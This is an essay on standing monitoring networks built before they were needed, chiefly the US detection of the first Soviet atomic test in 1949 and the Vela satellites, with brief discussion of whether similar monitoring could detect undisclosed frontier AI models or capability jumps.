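# Standing technical monitoring networks built before they were needed, and whether frontier AI could have one

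## What a standing monitoring network is and what it has to do

A standing monitoring network is a system of sensors, people and procedures that watches continuously for an event that may never happen. One such network uses seismometers to detect secret nuclear tests. Another uses satellites and radars to detect a missile attack on North America. Almost everything these networks record is ordinary activity, such as earthquakes, lightning, mining blasts and routine rocket launches. Most of the work is telling the rare event apart from this background.

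A standing monitoring network costs money every year and may produce no visible benefit, so it is hard to fund before a disaster. A few governments have still paid for one early, and their experience is relevant to frontier AI, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A company can train a frontier model and use it internally without anyone outside knowing it exists. Models' capabilities can also rise much faster than the earlier trend, which is called a capability jump. Frontier AI has only partial equivalents of a network that would detect hidden models or capability jumps, and whether it could have a full one depends first on what there is to detect.

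### What there is to sense

An event's signature is a physical or recorded trace that it leaves and that a sensor can detect. A nuclear explosion has several. It releases roughly 35 percent of its energy as heat, in an intense burst accompanied by a flash of light, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. In the air, the light comes as a very short flash followed by a longer one. The National Academies' *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research* explains that satellites can use this double flash to tell a nuclear explosion from lightning or chemical explosives. The explosion also emits X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, but the lower atmosphere absorbs most of them, so distant sensors can use them only to detect explosions at great height or in space. The blast sends a wave through whatever surrounds the bomb. In air, the wave eventually becomes sound too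 low to hear, which travels at about 300 meters a second. In rock it is a seismic wave, which travels at about 6 kilometers a second, and in the sea it is a sound that can carry for thousands of kilometers. The radioactive debris, a mixture of particles and gases, is the slowest signature because it drifts with the wind and may take days or weeks to reach a detector.

The strength of these signatures depends on the yield, the energy of the explosion, measured in tonnes or kilotons of TNT. Other events produce signals similar to each of them. Volcanic blasts, meteors and sonic booms make low-frequency sound in the air, and seismometers pick up many more such events. The National Research Council, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), put the background at more than 600 documented earthquakes a day, plus several million tons of chemical explosives that mines set off each year.

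An AI training run is the long calculation that produces a model. A company passes a very large body of text and other data through specialized chips, which adjust billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the amount of calculation and the chips that supply it. A frontier training run needs a great many chips working together for weeks or months, so it leaves traces in electricity use, chip purchases and the operator's logs. The finished model is a file of numbers, which a company can copy and move like any other file.

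A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips, along with their power supply and cooling. The largest ones are hard to hide, since they draw as much electricity as a town and turn nearly all of it into heat. But the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions with an existing one or do unrelated work, and these uses look much alike from outside.

An undisclosed model is one that the company that built it uses internally and that outsiders don't know about. Training it leaves the same traces as any other training, because the computation is the same whether or not the company later announces the result. A capability jump is even harder to detect, since it need not change electricity use at all. Sensors can pick up a bomb's signature without anyone's help, but a capability jump becomes visible only when somebody with access to the model gives it tasks and scores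 the answers.

### From the sensor to a decision

A signature is useful only if a sensor records it, the reading raises an alert, analysts identify the event, and they report it to someone with the authority to act. In *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role*, the Congressional Research Service lists much the same steps for earthquake alerts on the US West Coast: instruments, data links, an alert decision, and mass notification. Failure at one step can be enough to make the whole system fail, as the World Meteorological Organization notes about disaster warning in general in its *Global Survey EWS*.

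The chain can fail before any sensor is involved if the event leaves too faint a trace. The National Research Council considered two ways a country could hide an underground nuclear test like this. The country could explode the bomb inside a large cavity, which muffles the seismic wave, or time the explosion to coincide with big mining blasts. Both are difficult, and in its earlier 2002 assessment the council judged that they carried a significant chance of discovery except at very low yields.

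A monitoring network can't detect even a strong signature where it has no sensors. On December 26, 2004, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Sumatra raised a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. Alarms went off within minutes at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, at 3:07 p.m. on December 25 local time, according to a timeline from NOAA (2004), the US ocean and weather agency. But seismometers record the earthquake and not the wave, and the center had no buoys in the Indian Ocean. Waves began to strike Sri Lanka, India and Thailand at about 4:45 p.m. Hawaiian time, though NOAA marked that time as unverified. The center's staff learned of the destruction from a Reuters story posted at 7:12 p.m. Their only sea-level reading, from a gauge at Cocos Island, arrived at 7:25 p.m.

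The network issues an alert when a reading exceeds a set threshold. A threshold that is too high makes the network miss events, while one that is too low produces more alerts than the staff can handle. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem for the infrared satellites that watch for missile launches. The term "detection threshold" has a different meaning. It is the smallest event that a network reliably catches, and American intelligence agencies take "reliably" to mean at least 90 percent of the time.

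In June 1980, officers had to investigate warnings of a missile attack that no sensor had detected. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, sent a constant filler message to other command posts so that they would notice a dead line. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens.

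Detection means noticing that something happened, and identification means establishing what it was. Nuclear specialists divide identification into smaller steps. In the National Research Council's glossary, which draws on a 2010 US intelligence estimate, identification means establishing only that an event was an explosion. Characterization then means establishing that it was nuclear, from debris or from distinctive signatures that satellites detect, and attribution means naming the country or group responsible.

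On December 7, 1941, two privates operating the radar at Opana, on the north shore of O'ahu in Hawaii, detected a large formation of aircraft 137 miles away at 7:02 a.m. They telephoned the information center four minutes later, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. The lieutenant on duty, who was in his second day of training, took the formation for American B-17 bombers due from the West Coast and told the operators not to worry. The Japanese attack began at 7:50. "We had no identification people on staff yet," the lieutenant later explained. In 2004 the tsunami center also misjudged what it had detected, first putting the earthquake at about magnitude 8.0, which implies around a thirtieth of the energy of a 9.0.

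After a network correctly identifies an event, it still has to notify somebody. The tsunami center warned Indonesia and Australia, which belonged to the Pacific warning system, of a possible wave. India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives did not belong, and the director of the US National Weather Service told the Los Angeles Times that his agency had no contacts for them in its address book (*Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*). Smith (2006) points out in *Extreme Waves* that even if the message had arrived, these countries had no arrangements for issuing a warning.

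The people who ran the missile warning system had rehearsed that last step. Duty officers first held a conference to look at the data. If the threat seemed possible, a second conference brought in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third, which nobody had called as of October 1980, would have brought in the President.

### Why most alerts are false

When the event is rare, even a good network will mostly raise false alerts. Take an illustration with invented numbers. A network makes one check a day, and on a day when nothing has happened it raises an alert 1 percent of the time. That gives 3.65 false alerts a year. The event comes once in ten years and the network catches it 90 percent of the time, which adds 0.09 true alerts a year. Of 3.74 alerts a year, then, 0.09 are true, or about one in 42. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

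P(event | alert) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of the event on a given day (1 in 3,650), d is the share of events the network catches (0.9) and f is the false-alarm rate (0.01). Raising d hardly matters. Even if the network caught every event, only about one alert in 38 would be true. Cutting f to 0.001 would raise that to about one in five.

One way to reduce false alerts is to add a second sensor of a different kind. Suppose each sensor has the figures above, their errors are independent, and the network raises an alert only when both fire. False alerts then come about once in 27 years, and around seven alerts in ten are true, but the network catches 81 percent of events instead of 90. The American missile warning system used this principle, with satellites that sense the heat of a rocket motor and radars that track the missile itself. The calculation fails if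 one fault can affect both sensors, or if a fault occurs downstream of them, as it did with the chip in 1980.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be. Axelsson expected that people would then ignore the alarms, which is plausible, though he didn't measure it.

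Experience with real networks supports this arithmetic. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America, none of which was an attack. The alert that led to the discovery of the first Soviet atomic bomb test, in 1949, was the American network's 112th.

A long run of false alerts does not show that a network is broken, but it can do harm beyond tiring staff. In November 1979 a simulated attack somehow got onto NORAD's live displays, and ten fighters took off. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Hart and Goldwater held that the system as a whole had worked, since people caught the machines' errors. The political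 scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, and argued that the same false alert during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have gone much worse.

### Detecting and forecasting

All of this concerns events that have already begun, which makes it different from forecasting. The US Geological Survey explains the difference for earthquakes in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. An early warning goes out after the earthquake has started and gives people seconds or tens of seconds before the shaking arrives. A forecast gives the chance of an earthquake, usually an aftershock, within some period. A prediction would have to name the date, place and magnitude, and nobody has ever done that for a major earthquake.

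The value of a detection depends on how much time is left to use it. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, so a warning that takes an hour is useless. Detecting a nuclear test has no such deadline, because other governments still want to know that a country has a working bomb weeks after the test. Radioactive xenon from North Korea's 2013 test was still useful evidence when a station in Japan detected it 55 days later, as Wald recounts in *5 things that sound move or smell like a nuclear explosion*.

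Discovering an undisclosed AI model is detection, while extrapolating from past test scores to predict what models will do next year is forecasting. A network could be good at detection and bad at forecasting. Whether detection would come soon enough is less clear for AI than for bomb tests. It depends on how long a company has a new model before the model's use has serious effects, and that could be a long time or a very short one.

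### Three senses of "before it was needed"

A government can build a monitoring network before the threat exists. The United States began its search for Soviet atomic tests in 1947, when the Soviet Union had no bomb to test. This kind of early start is the hardest to defend because critics can fairly say there is nothing to find. But it also gives operators time to learn what normal background readings look like while mistakes do little harm.

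In other cases, the threat may be real but not yet covered by a treaty. The United States could monitor nuclear explosions "long before any test limitation treaties existed", according to the National Research Council, which also found that American security would require seismic monitoring of foreign tests whatever happened to the test ban. These networks serve the country that owns them and rely on national technical means, which are a state's own sensors, used without the help of the party being monitored. They can later be used for verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement or that its statements are true. Negotiators who already have such sensors know which promises they could check.

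The remaining possibility is that states have agreed on a treaty but it is not yet in force. The International Monitoring System, the sensor network of the nuclear test ban treaty, is in this position. About 83 percent of it was in place by February 2011. Its stations already send out data, but inspectors cannot visit the site of a suspicious event until the treaty takes effect. A network built before its treaty is in force may therefore have working sensors but lack the powers that would settle a doubtful case.

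A network can be early by one of these measures and late by another. The International Monitoring System is operating before its treaty has taken effect, but it came half a century after the first nuclear bomb. Frontier AI models already exist, so a network started now would be early only relative to more capable models and any future treaty about them. Some parts of a network can also be ready before others. In December 1941, Opana had its radar but not yet the people who could identify aircraft. The Indian Ocean had neither buoys nor a list of people to call, though experts had recommended a tsunami warning system there. According to NOAA, people had been raising the need for one outside the Pacific since 1985, "with little result".

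## The American long-range detection program, 1947 to 1949

When the American search for Soviet atomic tests began in 1947, most official forecasts put the first Soviet bomb several years away. By spring 1949 the Air Force was regularly sampling the air over the North Pacific for radioactive debris. On September 3 one of its planes collected debris from the first Soviet test, conducted five days earlier at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American officials named the test Joe 1, after Stalin.

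### How the Air Force got the job

Northrup and Rock, two scientists from the program, wrote its history for a classified CIA journal in 1966. They trace the idea to September 1946, when the head of the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, proposed continuous surveillance of the atmosphere to General Leslie Groves. Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, replied at the end of December that suitable instruments were feasible but needed development, and that a military agency should take charge, but months later none had done so.

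In April 1947, Lewis Strauss asked what anyone was doing to detect foreign atomic tests. He was a financier who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the American bomb program. He suggested that continuous monitoring of the upper atmosphere might be the only way to detect a test. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, he took the question to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who answered, "Hell! We must be doing it!" A few telephone calls established that they weren't. Strauss pressed for the armed services to take the job, pointing out that if they refused, the commission would have to ask Congress for planes and pilots, and Congress would then learn that nobody had been monitoring for tests.

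In June 1947 Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the new head of the Central Intelligence Group, estimated that a working system would take two years. He added that sampling flights could start at once, mainly to measure normal radioactivity, and might just catch a test. The commission's chairman answered, "We cannot regard a two-year period as acceptable or realistic." Hillenkoetter's estimate was about right, as routine flights began 22 months later, in April 1949. The Soviet test came less than five months after that.

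On September 16, 1947, General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Two days later they became the separate US Air Force. He told them to use existing people and facilities as far as possible. His directive provided no money and set no priority, and some officials later took the directive to mean that the Air Force should manage without extra funds. The Air Force already had aircraft for the work, because its weather squadrons flew converted B-29 bombers out of Alaska, downwind of the part of Central Asia where analysts guessed the Soviets would test.

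### The doubts about debris

Experts disagreed about whether seismic waves, sound or radioactive debris would reveal an explosion at such distances. A government committee on long-range detection concluded in 1947 that the necessary instruments were available, "actually or potentially". That December, a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" that they were available in either sense.

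Oppenheimer thought that if a bomb exploded high in the air, its debris would be too sparse and too fine to collect. "This program is nonsense," he said of the plan to collect debris from a thousand miles away. An explosion at that height would not shake the ground much either, and its sound might carry only a few hundred miles. Participants at an Air Force meeting in early March 1948 agreed that only the seismic method had promise, and only for explosions on the ground.

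Frederick Henriques, who was at that meeting, was chief scientist of Tracerlab, a two-year-old Boston company that made radiation instruments. The company had learned of the program by chance, when one of its engineers heard about a large secret order while repairing equipment at an Army laboratory. Henriques sat up most of the night in his hotel room doing calculations. The heat of an explosion vaporizes the bomb, so its debris starts out as loose atoms. Henriques worked out that the atoms would clump together as the vapor cooled ("this stuff has got to condense of itself and form particles"), and that the particles might be large enough for a filter to trap even without soil to stick to. The next day he showed the figures to Edward Teller, one of the commission's leading theorists, and Roderick Spence of Los Alamos, who found them promising.

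A test was only weeks away. In April and May 1948 the United States exploded three bombs at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, in a series called Sandstone. The main purpose was to try out new bomb designs, but the Air Force used the occasion to compare every detection method it could assemble. The aircraft alone flew 466 sorties, according to the historian Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*. Two Army teams even trained telescopes on the moon in case it reflected the flash. The US Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948) gives the results for the serious candidates:

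| Method | What it picked up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sound in the air | The explosions, at 1,000 to 1,700 miles | Poor understanding of how sound travels through the upper atmosphere |
| Seismographs | Signals within 500 miles | No sure way to tell an explosion from an earthquake |
| Radiation counters on the ground | The debris cloud, out to about 600 miles | Little debris reaches the ground farther away |
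| Filters on aircraft | Debris from all three bombs, at great distances | The plane has to fly through the cloud |
| Rainwater | Fairly large amounts of debris | Rain has to fall while the cloud is overhead |

Filters worked best because they concentrate debris from a huge volume of air. The Air Force estimated that such methods could detect debris at about a thousandth of the concentration a counter needed when measuring the air directly. Filters also give chemists a sample that can prove an atomic explosion took place, whereas a counter or microphone can show only that something unusual happened.

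The trial was easier than the real task because the crews knew when and where each bomb would go off. It also could not settle Oppenheimer's worry about explosions high in the air, because these bombs went off near the ground and drew up a lot of soil. But analysts examining the debris under a microscope found tiny, perfect metal spheres among the dirt. Condensing bomb vapor should leave such spheres, so Henriques's calculation looked sound.

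The Air Force admits in its report that the planners, in their rush to prepare, had given little thought to how a permanent system would fit together. When the tests ended, they left some of the equipment running as an interim network.

### From a filter paper to a date

In 1949 the network flew two missions a day from an air base near Fairbanks, Alaska. One went to the North Pole and back, and the other went to Japan and returned the next day. Each plane carried a 9-by-22-inch sheet of filter paper in a holder on the outside of the fuselage. The crews had not been told what the paper was for. Every three hours they depressurized the cabin and changed it, which exposed them to air as cold as −60°F.

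After each plane landed, technicians put its filter papers under a Geiger counter. Much of the natural radioactivity in air decays quickly, and at Sandstone a four-hour wait had usually been enough to tell it from bomb debris. The alert threshold for aircraft filters was at first 100 counts a minute. The program lowered it to 50 on August 1, 1949, after gaining more experience with background radioactivity.

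Papers that needed further analysis went to a Tracerlab laboratory in Berkeley, California. Chemists there dissolved them and separated out elements such as barium, cerium, molybdenum and zirconium. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave radioactive forms of these elements, called fission products, in known proportions. Each then decays at its own fixed rate, so the proportions change over time in a predictable way. The age of a sample follows from the ratio of any two of them:

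t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Here R₀ is the ratio at the moment of the explosion, R is the ratio the chemists measure, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay rates, each equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of about 2.75 days, and barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.75 days. The ratio of molybdenum-99 to barium-140 therefore drops by about 18 percent a day, and a sample with 14 percent of its original ratio is ten days old.

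The chemists calculated the date each fission product had formed, which they called its "radioactive birthday". A bomb creates all its fission products at once, so their birthdays should agree. A reactor produces them over weeks or months, so debris from a reactor leak would show a range of birthdays.

Meteorologists then traced the winds backward from where planes had encountered the debris. For Joe 1, they had no wind measurements over the Soviet Union and had to calculate the wind from air pressure, a method that Gordin says can be wrong by 25 percent in either direction. For air moving at 30 miles an hour, that is an error of 900 miles after five days.

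The Navy ran a much cheaper system alongside this one. In early 1948, Friedman, Lockhart, Blifford and their colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory noticed that a radiation counter on their roof gave higher readings when it rained (*Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, 1996). Rain washes both natural and artificial particles out of the air. To collect them, the chemists used a method from Washington's waterworks. They stirred aluminum sulfate into the rainwater, where it formed a fluffy solid that dragged fine particles to the bottom of the tank, then drained off the clear water and analyzed the sludge.

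In an early attempt, the group had janitors scrub the laboratory roof, then collected the next rain from it. The rain still contained high levels of fission products because the roof had absorbed debris from American tests and was slowly releasing it. The group then bought clean aluminum roofs of a thousand square feet each and set them up in Washington and on Kodiak Island in Alaska. The method could also reveal past explosions. In July 1948 a chemist found no fission products in Alaskan pond water, which the group took as evidence that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the air for several years.

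Secrecy made cooperation awkward. The Navy group sent all its technical findings to the Air Force and got little back. After two of the group's members wrote up their analysis of debris from Sandstone, officials classified the report so highly that for a time the two could not read it.

### The fight over money

In August 1948 the new Air Force detection office, known as AFOAT-1, asked for $30 million for research and development in the 1949 fiscal year. The Research and Development Board, which controlled the military services' research budgets, had to decide on the request, and Oppenheimer chaired its committee on atomic energy. The committee agreed to fund only work on sampling debris and studies of whether seismographs could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. It refused to fund further work on detecting explosions by sound, which it considered too ambiguous and unpromising at long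 range. The detection office appealed and lost. Its $30 million request was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million.

The quarrel went on for a year. In the spring of 1949 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, took it to the Joint Chiefs, who sent the board a memorandum. The board found the memorandum too vague and appointed a panel of consultants to study the matter. Meanwhile, the board's atomic energy committee advised, over Air Force dissent, that the money for long-range detection would be better spent in other fields. The Navy group, which had asked for $80,000 to set up a rainwater network, complained that the Air Force wanted $32 million for the aircraft.

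Oppenheimer had called debris sampling nonsense, but a few months later, after Sandstone, his committee backed it, and it was the method that worked. It would therefore be somewhat unfair to call the officials shortsighted. The committee was wrong about acoustic detection, however. When analysts went back to the acoustic records after Joe 1, they found faint signals at two stations that nobody had noticed at the time. According to Northrup and Rock, these signals established the place and hour of the explosion and a yield of about 20 kilotons. The debris could not have located the explosion nearly as well.

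### Alert 112

By the end of August 1949 the network had raised 111 alerts. Staff treated each one as a possible atomic test until they could show that it had another cause, such as a volcanic eruption or a normal fluctuation in background radioactivity. Some aircraft repeatedly returned radioactive, and staff eventually worked out that they were still contaminated from flying close to the explosions at Eniwetok. The false alerts gave Tracerlab's chemists a great deal of practice.

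Alert 112 reached the program's data center in Washington on the evening of Saturday, September 3. A filter paper exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, on a flight from Japan to Alaska, had given 85 counts a minute. Almost immediately, a second paper from the same plane gave 153. The station in Alaska kept measuring the first paper while the second traveled to Tracerlab. From the rate of decay in the readings, the staff in Washington could see that the material was fresh fission products. This was hard to believe because a chart from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and 1953 as the most likely.

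They spent the Labor Day weekend sending up more planes, partly to learn whether the first one had met the front of a radioactive cloud or its tail. By Monday evening they had a sample above 1,000 counts a minute. Tracerlab telephoned at 3:30 on Wednesday morning to report barium and cerium, and called again before nine to report molybdenum. Between September 3 and 16, the Air Force flew 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

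Identifying the source of the contamination took longer than detecting it. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which Hillenkoetter handed to President Truman on September 9, still listed rival explanations: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, or gases that had drifted out to sea from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington.

Several laboratories then ruled out the alternatives. Los Alamos received its own piece of filter paper and found that most of the radioactivity came from fission products probably no more than a month old. Navy chemists reached the same conclusion from rain that had fallen on Kodiak and Washington. Their samples provided an independent check because neither the Air Force nor Tracerlab had handled them. The British sent up their own aircraft after the Americans warned them that the cloud was about to pass north of Scotland. John Manley, a senior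 scientist at the commission, later recalled that 95 percent of the experts working on the data believed by September 14 that the cloud came from a bomb.

Meanwhile, the board's panel of consultants finished its study and recommended curtailing research on long-range detection and cutting the program's budget for the fiscal year below what the program had already committed. By September 16, higher officials had approved the cut and the board had ordered further spending stopped. The detection office told the board's chairman what it was working on, and he withdrew the order.

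A different panel, which included Oppenheimer, reviewed the evidence from all the laboratories. Its chairman was Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war. The panel concluded that an atomic bomb had exploded in Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a span that includes most of the Soviet Union. The mix of elements pointed to a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, much like the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

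*Invention & Technology* credits Tracerlab with dating the explosion to midnight Greenwich time on August 29, one hour before the true time. The official judgment was less exact. Vandenberg gave a range of August 26 to 29, and Gordin found that the government continued to believe the date was August 27 until the mid-1950s.

On September 23 officials met to settle the wording of a public announcement, and some of them wanted a few more days for chemical analysis. They then learned by telephone that a rumor about the test would be public within an hour. Truman announced the same day that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." Stalin's government had said nothing about its test and, according to Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, did not know that the Americans could detect one.

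### The forecast and the test

American intelligence had been wrong for years about when the Soviets would have a bomb. In December 1947 the CIA estimated that a Soviet bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly impossible before 1951. One intelligence director complained at the time that such optimism would give readers a false sense of security. The July 1948 estimate moved the earliest date to mid-1950 and made mid-1953 the most probable. The agencies repeated mid-1953 in July 1949, six weeks before the Soviet test. CIA analysts gave the same date on September 20, eleven days after their director had told the President about the radioactive air.

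If the government had timed its network to be ready by the forecast date of mid-1953, allowing two years to build it, work would have started in mid-1951, almost two years after Joe 1. A network timed to the earliest date, mid-1950, would still have been ready most of a year too late. The first test it detected would have been Joe 2, in September 1951, and the Americans might well have taken that for the first Soviet bomb. They might still have found evidence of Joe 1, since the Navy had shown that cisterns and ponds keep traces of old explosions. But traces found a year or two late would have been much harder to date, and someone would have had to think of looking for them.

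The network was ready in time because its founders did not wait for the forecast to become alarming. There is no sign that Strauss had better information about the Soviet program than the analysts did. He wanted to avoid what Burr calls an "atomic Pearl Harbor", so even a low probability of an early test was reason enough to start.

Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, doubts that the forecasters could have done better. He points out that people predicted a Soviet bomb in "five years" in 1945, 1947 and again in 1949, and that they often meant different things by having a bomb. Access to secrets did not help. Groves knew more than anyone about what building a bomb involved, and knew that the Americans and their allies controlled nearly all the world's known uranium. In late 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. He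 failed to allow for how much Stalin would take from the rest of the economy, or for what Soviet spies had learned. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was a long time away, and later admitted, "This was a bad guess." Some clues did suggest an earlier bomb. Burr describes secret reports, which the CIA's estimators never took into account, that a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany was making distilled calcium, a material used in producing uranium metal.

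The network could not make up for those failures, because it relied on debris that exists only after an explosion and so gave no warning before the test. Analysts learned nothing from the filters about the factories and reactors that had made the bomb, or about how many more bombs would follow. In October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," arguing that the estimate had been off by only a few months. Committee members reminded him that the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date.

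Other methods later filled part of this gap. The detection office learned to estimate Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a country extracts plutonium from reactor fuel. *Nuisance to nemesis*, a dissertation on fallout intelligence, ranks these estimates and fallout sampling among the most important American sources on Soviet strength in the early Cold War. To warn of a test, analysts had to see the preparations. Burr notes in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* that in 1964 satellite photographs allowed the United States to announce China's first test several weeks in advance. In 1998 analysts missed the signs that India was about to test, though the monitoring stations recorded the explosions.

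Luck played a limited part in 1949. The first filter measured 85 counts, which would not have raised an alert under the threshold used until August 1. But the second filter from the same flight measured 153, above even the old threshold, and planes were soon collecting far more radioactive samples. British help was useful but not essential. Without the American warning, the next British sampling flight would have been on September 14, and Burr thinks important evidence could have been lost. By then, though, nearly all the experts on the American side were already convinced.

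The program was luckier with its budget. The order to stop spending came about two weeks after the first radioactive filter, and the board withdrew the order because of that filter. If the Soviets had tested that winter instead, the order would presumably have stood. The weather planes might have kept flying, since they had other work, but it is much less clear who would have paid for the chemistry. The Air Force wanted a full network combining debris sampling with acoustic and seismic stations, and according to Burr, it got the money only after the Soviet test.

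## The Vela satellites

The network that detected Joe 1 relied on air to carry debris to its filters and sound to its acoustic stations. By the late 1950s, rockets could carry a bomb into space, where an explosion would give these instruments nothing to detect.

In March 1961 a government panel reviewed what the American network could do. Its chairman, J. B. Fisk, reported in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that the network had a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting and identifying an explosion of 5 kilotons or more in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China. Above 30 to 50 kilometers it had "essentially no capability", and at extreme altitudes it would miss even a megaton explosion.

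Vela, named after the Spanish verb for watching, was the American program to close this gap. Work started in 1959, before any treaty banned tests in space, and the first two satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after one took effect.

### Research without a treaty

Checking compliance with a test ban became a major sticking point at talks in Geneva in 1958, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). Late that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing, relying only on each other's word, and some Americans worried that tests would continue in secret. Space was a plausible place to hide them, and the United States had just exploded bombs there in a series called Argus. *Cold War watchmen* (Grant, 2020) explains that a bomb in space releases almost all its energy as X-rays because there is no air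 to absorb them, and that these X-rays are invisible and never reach the ground. A country could also hide a test by exploding the bomb behind the moon.

A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that satellites could detect such tests, and in March 1959 it recommended starting detailed engineering. The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959) records the panel's view that the need was "independent of any pending decisions on the status of the nuclear test program." The panel also wanted a study of what sensors the United States would need if Soviet space tests were legal, since its intelligence agencies would want to know about them either way. It also asked for better measurements of natural radiation in space. The first satellite had gone up only 17 months earlier, so nobody knew much about the background radiation a bomb detector would face.

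Ground stations could do part of the job. Panofsky (1959), in *Memorandum From Panofsky to Killian*, thought they could detect even a small unshielded bomb exploding 100,000 kilometers away, from its light and from the glow its X-rays would cause in the upper atmosphere. But a tester might be able to conceal the X-rays, and identifying the explosion would take a signal other than heat and light.

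The Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran the program. It had three parts, according to the entry *Vela* in the Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles. Vela Hotel was for detecting explosions in space, Vela Sierra was for detecting those in the atmosphere, and Vela Uniform was for using seismology to detect those underground. The nuclear weapons laboratories built the satellites' instruments. Los Alamos designed the radiation detectors, and Sandia designed the electronics that selected which readings to record.

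Fisk's panel warned in 1961 that its forecasts for high-altitude detection assumed the budget would rise to the level ARPA had originally recommended. ARPA approved funding for five launches that June. In September the Soviets resumed testing, and the Americans soon followed. In 1962, an American test in space knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles from the launch site, and damaged an estimated six or more satellites. For two years, engineers were building sensors to monitor a test ban while both governments tested openly.

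### How far away a hidden test would have to be

Fisk's panel estimated that a full set of satellites orbiting the Earth could detect an unshielded 100-kiloton explosion about 60 million kilometers away, and a one-megaton explosion about 200 million kilometers away. The relation between the two figures is geometry. Radiation spreads over an expanding sphere, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance, and the greatest range R at which a sensor can detect a bomb grows with the square root of the yield Y:

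R₂ / R₁ = √(Y₂ / Y₁) = √(1,000 / 100) ≈ 3.2

With only ground stations to avoid, a tester could escape detection about a million kilometers out, more than twice as far as the Moon. With the satellites in place, the tester would have to go around 100 million kilometers, two-thirds of the distance to the Sun. Fisk estimated that preparing a test in the nearer region would cost roughly $100 million, plus $10 million to $12 million for each further launch. Going farther might not cost much more, but the rocket would take much longer to get there.

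The weak point was shielding, because 100 to 200 pounds of it between the bomb and the satellites could bring the safe distance back down to about a million kilometers. Satellites orbiting the Sun would have forced the tester to carry several thousand pounds of shielding, but the Vela program never launched any.

The panel also considered having inspectors examine every space vehicle before launch, which, unlike using satellites, would have required permission. The inspectors might have had to take a vehicle apart to look for uranium or plutonium, and the panel saw "many obvious political difficulties" in that.

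### Sensors that had to agree

Each launch carried two satellites, which moved to opposite sides of the same circular orbit so that no part of the Earth was hidden from both. They orbited at an altitude of 60,000 to 70,000 miles, well outside the Van Allen belts, where the Earth's magnetic field traps particles that would have swamped the detectors. The first satellites weighed a little over 400 pounds and had 20 sides, with an X-ray detector at each of the 12 corners and gamma-ray and neutron detectors inside.

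An X-ray flash alone was not enough to identify a bomb, because natural radiation in space can also set off a detector. According to *A Brief History of the Discovery of Cosmic Gamma-Ray Bursts* (Bonnell and Klebesadel, 1996), gamma rays arriving at the same moment would support the identification, and neutrons would support it further. Other instruments measured the background radiation. Fisk's panel still thought that signals on more than one instrument would amount to "a strong presumption" of a nuclear explosion rather than proof.

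The designers also planned for tests hidden behind a thick shield or the moon. Either could hide the first flash, but the explosion would then throw out a cloud of radioactive debris that expanded too fast and too far to stay hidden. The designers therefore built the electronics to detect the later gamma rays from this cloud. This feature turned out to matter for more than detecting tests, because it let the satellites record how a burst of gamma rays rose and fell over several seconds.

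### The double flash

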